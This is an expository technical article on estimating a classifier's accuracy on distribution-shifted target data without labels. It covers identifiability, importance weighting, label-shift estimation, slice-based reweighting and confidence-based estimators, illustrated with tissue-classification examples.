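# Estimating a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels

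## What is being estimated, and from what data

Label-free accuracy estimation is the task of predicting how often a trained classifier will be right on new data before anyone has checked its answers. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers normally measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on examples that were kept out of training and have known correct classes, or labels. The result applies to later inputs only if they come from the same sort of data. Often the classifier is instead used in a different hospital, country or year, and the labels needed to measure its accuracy there do not exist yet.

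Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, set the problem out as follows. There is a classifier $f$, which stays fixed throughout. There is a validation set, a collection of labeled examples from the source distribution, meaning the kind of data on which the developers trained $f$. And there is a collection of unlabeled inputs from the target distribution $T$, meaning the data that $f$ meets in use. The quantity sought is one number,

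$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim T}\big(f(x)=y\big),$$

the probability that $f$ gives the right label $y$ for an input $x$ drawn from $T$. With labels for a sample of target inputs, anyone could estimate it by counting the correct predictions. Without them, a method has to infer the count from the outputs of $f$ on the target inputs, together with whatever the labeled source data reveal about how such outputs relate to correctness. The result is a label-free estimate.

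Some methods need more than this minimum. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on broad collections of images and text. Several earlier methods need labeled examples from other shifted datasets, and Garg and colleagues object that practitioners may not have such datasets before deploying a model.

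### A tissue classifier at a new hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. For one of them, the researchers cut microscope slides of lymph node tissue from five hospitals in the Netherlands into small square patches and trained a network to predict whether the center of a patch contains breast cancer tissue. Half the patches do, so guessing yields 50% accuracy. The network was trained on patches from three of the hospitals and reached 93.2% accuracy on held-back patches from the same three, averaged over ten training runs. Its accuracy was 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth, which the researchers had picked because its patches looked the most unusual. Someone relying on the validation accuracy would have expected about 7 errors per 100 patches at the fifth hospital, but the network made about 30.

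The network was a DenseNet-121, an image model trained from scratch, and the results are six years old. A current pretrained model may well lose less accuracy, but the reason for the gap still applies. Held-back patches from the first three hospitals are drawn at random from the same mixture of patients, dyes and scanners as the training patches, so the share of correct answers on many such patches approaches the true accuracy for that mixture. The fifth hospital has a different mixture, and earlier work points to tissue staining as the main difference. Collecting more validation patches from the first three hospitals would only make the estimate of accuracy at those three more precise.

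To test whether the tissue at the fifth hospital was simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of the loss. They also found that accuracy varied much more at the fifth hospital than at the fourth across training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the fifth. So even a labeled score from one new hospital was a poor guide to which run would do well at another.

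Labels for the fifth hospital would let us measure the model's accuracy there directly, but someone has to make them. Only 50 of the 1,000 slides in the original collection have tumor outlines drawn by pathologists, and the other 950 can serve only as unlabeled data. In another *WILDS* dataset, which maps wealth from satellite images, the labels come from household surveys that are expensive to run and that many countries lack. If the target distribution keeps changing, new labels are needed each time. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision that a label-free estimate could inform, which is whether to use a medical imaging model trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai in Guangzhou hospitals, where images are available but diagnoses for them are not.

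Accuracy is a coarse summary even when known exactly, because it counts a missed tumor and a false alarm equally. Missed tumors carry the greater clinical risk in this dataset, according to *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025).

### Three other tasks that use the same data

Shift detection also uses labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs, but its goal is to determine whether the inputs have changed at all. Statistical tests can detect a change, with difficulty, but a change in the inputs does not necessarily make the classifier less accurate. Koh and colleagues left several real shifts out of their benchmark because models lost no appreciable accuracy under them, including object recognition for driving in new locations and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews by new users. Detecting only the harmful changes is a further problem,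 discussed under the monitoring of deployed systems. A related task, out-of-distribution detection, identifies individual inputs that belong to none of the known classes, so that the classifier can decline to answer. Accuracy estimation, by contrast, usually assumes that source and target share the same classes.

Adaptation uses the target inputs to change the classifier so that it performs better on them, while estimation leaves the classifier unchanged. Estimation can follow adaptation, because the adapted classifier's accuracy on the target is also unknown.

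Identifying which individual predictions are wrong is harder than estimating overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 patches right, and a method flags 20 patches as errors. The resulting accuracy estimate of 80% is exact even if every flagged prediction is correct, because the false alarms and the missed errors cancel. A perfect list of wrong predictions would also give the accuracy, but a doctor cannot use the accuracy alone to decide whether to recheck one patient's slide.

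### Four kinds of shift

The probability of drawing an input $x$ with label $y$ factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and researchers name shifts according to which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while the probability of each label given the input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a new hospital might send more patches of fatty tissue, but any particular patch is as likely to contain tumor as before. Garg and colleagues also require that every input that occurs in the target be possible in the source. A new stain makes this condition doubtful, because patches of its color may hardly occur in the source data.

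Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. For example, a hospital with sicker patients has more tumor patches, but they look like the tumor patches at other hospitals.

The labeling rule can change, so that the same input receives a different label. This is concept shift, a change in $p(y\mid x)$. It would occur if pathologists at the new hospital counted as tumor some small cell clusters that their colleagues had dismissed. Yu and colleagues report that concept shift is common in tabular data and rarer in images and text, and they attribute this to unrecorded variables. For example, if a table of taxi trips omits the weather, identical rows from two cities can have different outcomes.

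In subpopulation shift, the target contains only groups that were already in the training data, but in different proportions. In one *WILDS* dataset, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the groups are comments that mention particular demographic identities. Koh and colleagues measured a classifier's accuracy at 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group. On a platform whose comments came mostly from that group, accuracy would be near the lower figure. The gap arose partly because the classifier had learned to associate the mention of certain identities with toxicity. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the source data and weakens elsewhere.

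Real shifts mix these kinds. When a model trained on one large collection of chest X-rays is applied to a collection from different hospitals, disease prevalence, X-ray angle and image contrast all differ at once. Unlabeled inputs generally don't reveal which kind of shift has occurred, and *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives this as the reason its method doesn't assume one. This matters for estimation because Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator works for every kind of shift.

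### Confidence, calibration and temperature scaling

Most classifiers output more than a class. A neural network first computes a raw score $z_j$ for each class $j$, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 by default. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

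Suppose the classifier gives each of 1,000 source patches a raw score of 3 for tumor and 0 for normal tissue. At $\tau=1$ it predicts tumor with confidence 0.95, but only 820 of the predictions are right, so it is overconfident. If a classifier is calibrated, predictions made with confidence $q$ are correct a fraction $q$ of the time, so the confidence here should be 0.82. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every raw score by a single temperature $\tau$ fitted on source data. Dividing by 2 turns the scores into 1.5 and 0 and lowers the confidence to 0.82. No prediction changes, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number preserves their order. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. Li and colleagues needed such a correction for CLIP, a foundation model that matches images to text, because its raw scores yield nearly equal probabilities for every class even when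 its top choice is correct.

This definition concerns only the class that the classifier picks. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes it from classwise calibration, where the probabilities for one given class are right, and complete calibration, where the probabilities for all classes are right. The stricter forms matter for methods that use the whole set of probabilities, as many label shift methods do.

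If a classifier were calibrated on the target distribution, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, and no labels would be needed. But the developers fitted the temperature on source data. Suppose 1,000 patches at the new hospital again receive scores of 3 and 0, but only 700 of the predictions are right. The confidence after scaling is still 0.82, so the estimate is 12 points too high. Garg and colleagues observe that deep networks calibrated on source data are rarely calibrated on a new kind of data, and Li and colleagues give the same reason for not tuning CLIP's temperature on labeled source data. They instead fit it on the unlabeled target inputs, choosing the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities closest to those of the classifier under test. This puts the two models on a common scale but doesn't guarantee that the scale is right.

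### Judging an estimate

Researchers test an estimator on labeled datasets by hiding the labels from it and comparing its estimates with the true accuracy. They commonly use three measures, which can disagree. The table uses invented numbers for four classifiers with true accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% at one new hospital.

| Estimator | Estimated accuracies (%) | MAE (points) | Coverage | Rank correlation |
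|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92, 83, 74, 65 | 3.5 | 0% | 1.0 |
| B | 80, 70, 60, 50 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| C | 78, 84, 66, 70 | 7.5 | 50% | 0.6 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, ignoring its direction. It suits someone who has to report a score, and that person should prefer estimator A. Published comparisons average the gap over many shifts and classifiers. The best method in Li and colleagues' comparison had an average MAE of 6.53 points, against 6.72 for the runner-up, but it came first on only 6 of 18 test datasets, so results varied considerably between datasets. An error of that size is tolerable for some purposes, but if a hospital requires 85% accuracy, an estimate of 88% with a typical miss of six or seven points is not enough to decide whether to install the classifier.

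Rank correlation measures how well the estimates put the cases in the right order. Spearman's version compares the estimated and true ranks and runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, with values near 0 meaning no relation. A hospital choosing among the four classifiers needs only the right order. A and B both identify the best classifier, and B's constant error of ten points doesn't affect the choice. Using C, the hospital would choose the second best. A weighted form of Kendall's coefficient, another rank correlation, counts mistakes near the top of the list more heavily, which suits a user who will take only the top-ranked case.

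Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, treat ranking many models on one dataset as a separate task from scoring one model on many datasets. They find that an estimator can rank models well on one dataset and poorly on another. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy as the share of target inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on source data. It ranked models almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of photographs for a standard object recognition test, with a Spearman correlation of 0.994. For 45 networks on the hospital data above, the correlation was 0.111, little better than a random ordering. The nuclear norm, a score that is high when predictions are both confident and spread over many classes, reached 0.939 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.772 on the hospital data. Because this score is not in percentage points, Deng and colleagues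 convert it to an accuracy by fitting a line on artificially corrupted images with known labels. A high correlation therefore does not guarantee a low MAE.

Coverage is the share of shifts (in the table, of classifiers) on which the true error does not exceed the predicted error. Someone guarding against overestimated accuracy needs this measure and would choose estimator B over A, which overstates accuracy every time. If a method claims to give an upper limit on error, a single case where the true error exceeds that limit makes the claim false. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) calls such a bound invalid and notes that a flaw in the computation can make a bound look tight because it falls below the true error. High coverage alone is easy to get by predicting 100% error everywhere, so Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under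 Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, report coverage and MAE together. When they dropped the term that allows for sampling error from their bound, MAE improved but the bound lost some coverage.

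## When unlabeled data can determine accuracy and when it cannot

Suppose a hospital has unlimited unlabeled patches from its own slides, and the classifier's developers have unlimited labeled source patches. The hospital may still be unable to determine the classifier's accuracy on its slides, because different sets of target labels, implying different accuracies, can fit all of this data. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited observations and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Target accuracy isn't identifiable from unlabeled inputs alone, so every estimator relies on an assumption that rules out all but one value.

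### One set of observations, several accuracies

A deliberately crude classifier takes a single binary feature $x$, which is 1 for a dark patch and 0 for a pale one, and predicts tumor whenever $x=1$. In the source data, half the patches contain tumor, and 90% of tumor patches and 30% of normal patches are dark. The classifier is therefore right on 90% of tumor patches and 70% of normal ones, or 80% overall. At the new hospital, 84% of patches are dark, up from 60% in the source.

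Under label shift, tumor patches in the shifted data are still dark 90% of the time and normal patches 30% of the time. Since 84% of all the shifted patches are dark, the share of tumor patches $\pi$ must satisfy $0.9\pi+0.3(1-\pi)=0.84$, which gives $\pi=0.9$. A classifier that labels dark patches as tumor and the rest as normal therefore has accuracy $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.7=0.88$.

Under covariate shift, a dark patch still has a 75% chance of containing tumor, as in the source, and a pale patch still has an 87.5% chance of being normal. Accuracy is then $0.84\times0.75+0.16\times0.875=0.77$.

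| Per 1,000 patches | Source | Target, label shift | Target, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, tumor | 450 | 810 | 630 |
| Dark, normal | 150 | 30 | 210 |
| Pale, tumor | 50 | 90 | 20 |
| Pale, normal | 350 | 70 | 140 |
| Correct predictions | 800 | 880 | 770 |

Both target columns have 840 dark patches and 160 pale ones, and the hospital can see only these counts. Under label shift the classifier is more accurate than it was on source data, and under covariate shift it is less accurate. More unlabeled patches would give a more precise estimate of the 84% share of dark patches, but they would not show which shift had occurred.

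A new dye might also darken both kinds of patches, so that 98% of tumor patches and 70% of normal ones are dark, while the classes stay equally common. In that case, 84% of all patches are again dark, and the accuracy is 64%.

### The general condition

Garg and colleagues state the general result in Proposition 1. Suppose we know the source distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and the distribution of target inputs $p_t(x)$ exactly, and make some assumption about the shift. Then the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if together these determine a unique $p_t(y\mid x)$, the probability of each target label given the input.

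The "if" half is simple. Accuracy is an average over target inputs,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(f)=\sum_x p_t(x)\,p_t\big(y=f(x)\mid x\big),$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. Once $p_t(y\mid x)$ is known, so is everything on the right.

For the "only if" half, suppose that two different versions of $p_t(y\mid x)$, call them $p$ and $p'$, both fit, and that they differ on inputs that occur in the target. With two classes, we can build a classifier whose error differs between them. It predicts 0 wherever $p$ gives class 1 a higher probability than $p'$ does, and 1 wherever $p$ gives class 1 a lower probability. On these inputs it is wrong more often under $p$ than under $p'$, and on all other inputs it is wrong equally often under both. Its total error is therefore higher under $p$, and no observation can settle whether $p$ or $p'$ is right. In the example, tumor is more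 probable under label shift than under covariate shift for both dark and pale patches, so this classifier calls every patch normal. Its accuracy is 10% under label shift and 35% under covariate shift.

The recipe picks the classifier after looking at the two candidate labelings, but a hospital's classifier is already fixed. For a fixed classifier, knowing $p_t(y\mid x)$ is sufficient but not necessary for knowing the accuracy. Suppose the detector had been right on 80% of tumor patches and 80% of normal ones. Label shift then implies 80% accuracy for any mix of classes. Covariate shift also implies 80%, because in balanced source data the detector classifies 80% of dark patches and 80% of pale patches correctly. Yet the two assumptions imply different values of $p_t(y\mid x)$. If 74% of target patches are dark, the probability that a dark one contains tumor is 97% under label shift and 80%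 under covariate shift. As long as one of the two assumptions holds, we know the accuracy without knowing how likely a dark patch is to contain tumor.

Garg and colleagues state their result for arbitrary classifiers, so this is not a counterexample. But it does narrow their summary that identifying accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier. The accuracy of one fixed $f$ is a single average, so an assumption that determines that average is enough. Calibration on the target distribution would be such an assumption, and several estimators in later sections rely on assumptions about classifiers rather than shifts. Some assumption is still necessary, since the unseen labels could match all of the classifier's predictions or none of them.

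Garg and colleagues derive Corollary 1 from Proposition 1. It states that without assumptions on the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. The table shows why. The observations in the two target columns are identical, so an estimator returns the same number for both. An estimate of 88% is 11 points too high under covariate shift, and an estimate of 82.5%, midway between the two true accuracies, is off by 5.5 points in both cases.

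Their illustration uses a single continuous input that follows one bell curve for class 0 and another for class 1, with the classes mixed in different proportions in source and target. They conclude that covariate shift and label shift imply different errors for every classifier, but one term in their calculation has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, the two errors are equal for some classifiers. This happens, for instance, when the source classes are equally common and the classifier's threshold is midway between the curves, which is the continuous version of the 80%/80% detector. The corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

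### Earlier impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) had already used two labelings that nobody can tell apart to show when learning a good target classifier is impossible. The learner in that paper receives the same data that an accuracy estimator does.

In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source occupies the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target occupies the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both distributions, so their labels cannot conflict. The two sets of inputs are nearly indistinguishable by their distance measure, which compares how much probability each distribution puts on any interval. But a threshold classifier trained on the source is wrong on almost every target point.

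In the proof, the unseen target labels are either all 0 or all 1. Any classifier's errors under these two labelings add up to 100%, so its error is at least 50% under one of them. Covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough for learning, and neither are covariate shift and the existence of one classifier that does well on both distributions. Similar inputs and a jointly good classifier are enough together, with or without covariate shift.

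These theorems are about learning, but the construction also makes accurate estimation impossible. A classifier that always predicts 0 has a target accuracy of 100% under one labeling and 0% under the other, so any estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points under one of them.

The source and target in this example never share a point. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving every point a tiny probability under the source would make the two overlap without changing the outcome, because a sample of realistic size would still miss the target's points. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabeled target inputs, which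 are easy to collect.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

If covariate shift does hold and the target inputs all lie within the range of the source, there is a direct way to compute accuracy. Importance weighting counts each labeled source example in proportion to how much more common its input is in the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x)=y\}\right].$$

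Here $S$ is the source distribution, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, dark patches get weight $0.84/0.60=1.4$ and pale ones $0.16/0.40=0.4$. The 450 correct predictions on dark patches then count as 630 and the 350 on pale patches as 140, which add up to the 770 in the table.

For real images, nobody knows the two densities. A common approach is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no class labels. If it estimates that an input is four times as likely to come from the target as from the source, the input's weight is four, after an adjustment for the sizes of the two samples.

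Importance weighting reweights labeled source examples, so it ignores inputs that occur only in the target. Even an irrelevant feature can cause this problem. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features, where only one affects whether the classifier is right and the other takes entirely different values in source and target. Every source example then has target density zero, so the estimated accuracy is zero regardless of the true accuracy. A dye that only the new hospital uses could have this effect, even if the classifier handled it well.

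When source and target data overlap only partially, accuracy estimates are erratic. Suppose 5 of 1,000 source patches carry a dye that half the target patches carry. Each of the five gets a weight of 100, so misclassifying one of them moves the estimated accuracy by ten points. Limiting large weights reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces bias, as Chow (2022) describes in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that the variance of the weights can be infinite even for a shift between two simple bell curves.

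### Estimating the class frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, each source example of class $j$ gets weight $w_j=p_t(y=j)/p_s(y=j)$, the factor by which the class's frequency changes from source to target. These weights can't be computed directly without target labels, so Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover them from the classifier's predictions $\hat y=f(x)$.

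Because inputs within each class look the same in source and target, the classifier makes the same mistakes on each class at the same rates. The share of target inputs that it assigns to class $i$ is therefore

$$p_t(\hat y=i)=\sum_j p_s(\hat y=i,\,y=j)\,w_j .$$

We can measure the left side on unlabeled target inputs. The confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true classes on labeled source data, gives the coefficients on the right. With $k$ classes, we have $k$ equations in $k$ unknowns. For the detector, the equations are $0.84=0.45w_1+0.15w_0$ and $0.16=0.05w_1+0.35w_0$, and solving them gives $w_1=1.8$ and $w_0=0.2$. Weighting the correct source predictions by these values gives $450\times1.8+350\times0.2=880$ correct predictions per 1,000 target inputs.

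The method works even for a classifier that is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, provided every target class occurs in the source and the confusion matrix is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if, for example, the classifier's predictions are distributed identically for two classes, because a rise in one class then can't be distinguished from a rise in the other. A nearly non-invertible matrix magnifies measurement errors. Suppose 95% of tumor patches and 85% of normal ones were dark. An error of one percentage point in the measured share of dark patches would become an error of ten points in the estimated share of tumors. Because the classifier is right on 95% of tumor patches and only 15% of normal ones, the accuracy estimate would then be off by eight points. Similarly, the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove grows with the inverse square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

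An older alternative uses the classifier's probabilities, not just its top choices. It starts from the source class frequencies, adjusts the probabilities on each target input to match them, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new class frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies settle. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports that this procedure beat the confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons when the probabilities were suitably calibrated, but that it needs complete calibration to converge to the right answer. The paper's own method updates the class frequencies one input at a time, starting from the most confident predictions, and requires less calibration. Chow derives an estimator with the smallest large-sample variance in a broad family that includes nearly all existing estimators, and finds the largest gains when target inputs far outnumber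 source examples.

All these estimators assume label shift, so a better one only gets closer to the answer that label shift implies. If label shift holds, each class keeps its own recall (the share of its members that the classifier gets right), and overall accuracy can't fall below the lowest class recall, which is 70% for the detector. The new dye violates label shift, and accuracy under it was 64%.

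### Reweighting by slices

A new stain changes how patches of both classes look, so the label shift assumption fails. It can also leave too little overlap between source and target for plain importance weighting. Mandoline, a method from Chen and colleagues, instead computes weights from a few slicing functions written by the user. These are short rules that sort inputs into groups, such as whether a photograph is blurry or whether a sentence contains "not". Mandoline estimates how much more or less common each combination of groups is in the target than in the source, and weights the source examples accordingly.

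The method divides the properties of an input into four kinds: those that shift, matter to the task and are known to the user; those that shift and matter but that the user has missed; those that shift but don't matter, like the irrelevant feature above; and those that don't shift. Weighting on the properties that both shift and matter is enough to recover the target accuracy, so the user can ignore the rest, which avoids most of the problems with overlap and variance. The method still assumes that the probability of a label given the full input is unchanged.

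Chen and colleagues bound the error of the estimate by the sum of three terms. The first is bias from relevant shifts that no slice captures, which more data does not reduce. The second is bias from rules that assign inputs to the wrong slices. The user can supply a guess at how reliable each rule is, and the method uses it to correct the weights. The third is sampling error, which shrinks with more data.

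When the slices capture the shift, the estimates are very accurate. In one test, the share of blurry photographs of faces rose from 1% to 30%, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. With a single slice for blur, Mandoline's estimates were off by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.53 for the best ordinary importance weighting and 1.74 for simply reporting source accuracy. Ordinary weighting did better on online comments with a changed mix of identity groups, where it was off by 0.03 points and Mandoline by 0.12.

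A harder test used eight language models and a shift from one collection of sentence pairs to a more varied one. The models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Mandoline used nine slices based on the models' predictions and uncertainty. Its accuracy estimates were off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the best alternative and 6.2 for the unadjusted source accuracy. Its worst error was 5.9 points, while every alternative had a worst error above 14.

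A test on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to defeat models that rely on shared words, shows most clearly how much the accuracy estimate depends on the slices. With one slice, for word overlap, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices one at a time reduced the error to 11.8, 6.9 and 5.9 points, and a last slice built from ordinary importance weights reduced it to 0.6. These results would be hard to reproduce in practice for two reasons. The original source data had almost no examples of the critical kind, so the researchers moved 1% of HANS, with labels, into it. Also, only someone with the target labels can see the error fall and tell which slices are still missing.

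Garg and colleagues tested a version that requires no human judgment, with the classifier's confidence as the only slice. After temperature scaling, its average error was 2.3 points on product reviews, 4.3 on satellite images, and between 22 and 32 on photographs of subtypes absent from the source data. In a simulation, they also found that the estimate depended heavily on how they divided confidence into bins.

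### Checking the assumption without labels

Unlabeled inputs help little in deciding whether to assume covariate shift. They can only be used to check overlap, meaning whether all target inputs could also occur in the source. If they all could, covariate shift remains possible whatever the target inputs look like.

Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes in some proportion. For the detector, this means the share of dark patches must lie between 30% and 90%, so a share of 95% would rule label shift out. Richer inputs allow a stricter check. Passing such a check is only weak evidence of label shift, because other kinds of shift may fit the same inputs. In Garg and colleagues' bell-curve example, the target inputs are an exact mixture of the source classes, and covariate shift fits them equally well.

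Lipton and colleagues offer a statistical test that compares the classifier's predictions on source and target data, but it assumes label shift and checks only whether the class frequencies have changed. For the detector, it would indicate such a change under all three explanations of the 84%, including the dye, which leaves the frequencies unchanged. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that most assumptions of this kind are untestable in practice, and that few researchers try to test them even in controlled settings where they could.

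The choice of assumption then has to come from knowledge of how the data arise. Lipton and colleagues base it on whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label. Diseases cause symptoms, so during an epidemic pneumonia becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same, and the probability of pneumonia given a cough goes up. This is label shift, and an estimate that assumes covariate shift would be wrong. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the label.

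Making the wrong adjustment can be worse than making none. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They simulated two causes of lower recorded activity. In one simulation, less active customers became more common. In the other, a fault in the data pipeline set the activity of half the customers to zero while their behavior stayed the same. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

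| Cause of the lower activity | No adjustment | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The entries are mean absolute errors. Optimal transport, an alternative to importance weighting, matches each target input to a labeled source input and gives it that input's label, assuming that the inputs have changed but the labels have not. Each method did well where its assumption held and worse than no adjustment elsewhere. Leest and colleagues propose to identify the cause of a shift by monitoring the pipeline, for example by logging failed table joins, and then to reproduce the observed faults on labeled data. This requires information that the inputs alone don't contain.

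### What recent theory adds

A standard bound in learning theory limits the target error of a classifier $h$ to the sum of its source error, a discrepancy term, and the joint error $\lambda$. The discrepancy compares how often $h$ disagrees with other classifiers on target inputs and on source inputs. The joint error is the smallest total of source and target error that any single classifier in a chosen set $\mathcal F$ achieves. Unlabeled data suffice to estimate the discrepancy, but estimating $\lambda$ generally requires target labels. The trained-critic bound, covered in its own section below, replaces $\lambda$ with a different assumption.

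Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, shows that one can merge the source error and the discrepancy into a single smaller quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error:

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(\mathcal F,h)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\Big(P_T[h(x)\neq g(x)]-P_S[y\neq g(x)]\Big).$$

$\mathrm{SMAE}(\mathcal F,h)$ is the disagreement between $g$ and $h$ on target inputs minus $g$'s error on source data, maximized over classifiers $g$ in $\mathcal F$. Both quantities are observable. The target error of $h$ is at most $\mathrm{SMAE}(\mathcal F,h)+\lambda$.

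For the detector, let $\mathcal F$ contain the four possible rules for a binary input: follow $x$, reverse it, always predict tumor, and never predict tumor. The observable part of the older bound is $0.20+0.24=0.44$. The shift multiaccuracy error is 0.34, from the rule that never predicts tumor. Both values are the same under either shift, but $\lambda$ is 0.32 under label shift and 0.43 under covariate shift. The improved bound limits the target error to 66% under label shift, where the true error is 12%, and to 77% under covariate shift, where it is 23%. The bound is valid but too loose to be useful for this detector, and the hospital couldn't compute it without knowing $\lambda$.

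Stavropoulos builds on a line of work in which the learning algorithm may refuse to return a classifier if it can't certify that the classifier's source performance carries over to the target. The algorithm must return one when source and target inputs have the same distribution. Even when it returns a classifier, the guarantee includes $\lambda$, so the algorithm can't detect a change in the labeling rule that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

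## Confidence scores as an estimate of accuracy

Importance weighting and related methods make assumptions about how the data changed. The methods in this section instead assume that the classifier's confidence relates to its correctness on target data in a way that can be learned from source data. They take little compute because they need only the classifier's probabilities on the target inputs and a few numbers from the labeled validation set. They differ in what they assume stays the same between source and target, so their estimates differ too. Throughout, $q(x)=\max_j p_j(x)$ is the classifier's confidence on input $x$.

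### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the mean confidence on the target inputs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\mathrm{AC}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,[q(x)].$$

A classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the target distribution, because confidence and accuracy then match at every level. Calibration is not necessary, because overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves the same result for each predicted class. For example, if the scores of the tumor predictions are calibrated on current data, their mean is the share of tumor predictions that are right.

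Suppose the crude tissue detector from the previous section reports the source frequencies as its confidence, 0.75 for a dark patch and 0.875 for a pale one, so that it is perfectly calibrated on source data. At the new hospital, where 84% of patches are dark, its average confidence is $0.84\times0.75+0.16\times0.875=0.77$, which matches its accuracy under covariate shift. Its average confidence is also 77% under label shift, where its accuracy was 88%, and under the new dye, where its accuracy was 64%.

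However, covariate shift alone does not guarantee a correct estimate. The detector has only two possible inputs, each with its own confidence, but a real network gives the same confidence to many different inputs. Suppose patches with confidence 0.8 come in two textures, equally common in the source, and the network is right on 90% of one and 70% of the other. The confidence of 0.8 is then calibrated on the source. At a hospital where these patches all have the second texture, the network is right on 70% of them, although its confidence is still 0.8 and no patch has changed its label.

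### Difference of confidences

Networks are often overconfident even on source data, and there the size of the excess is measurable. Guillory and colleagues take it into account. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, start from the source accuracy and subtract the drop in average confidence:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\mathrm{DoC}}=\mathrm{Acc}_S(f)-\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}[q(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[q(x)]\Big).$$

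The term in brackets is the difference of confidences (DoC). The estimate is exact when the calibration gap, average confidence minus accuracy, is the same on target as on source. For example, if a classifier is ten points overconfident on both, its average confidence overestimates its accuracy by ten points, but the DoC estimate is still exact. Garg and colleagues print the version for error with the two confidence terms swapped, which would make the estimated error rise with confidence. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives the correct version.

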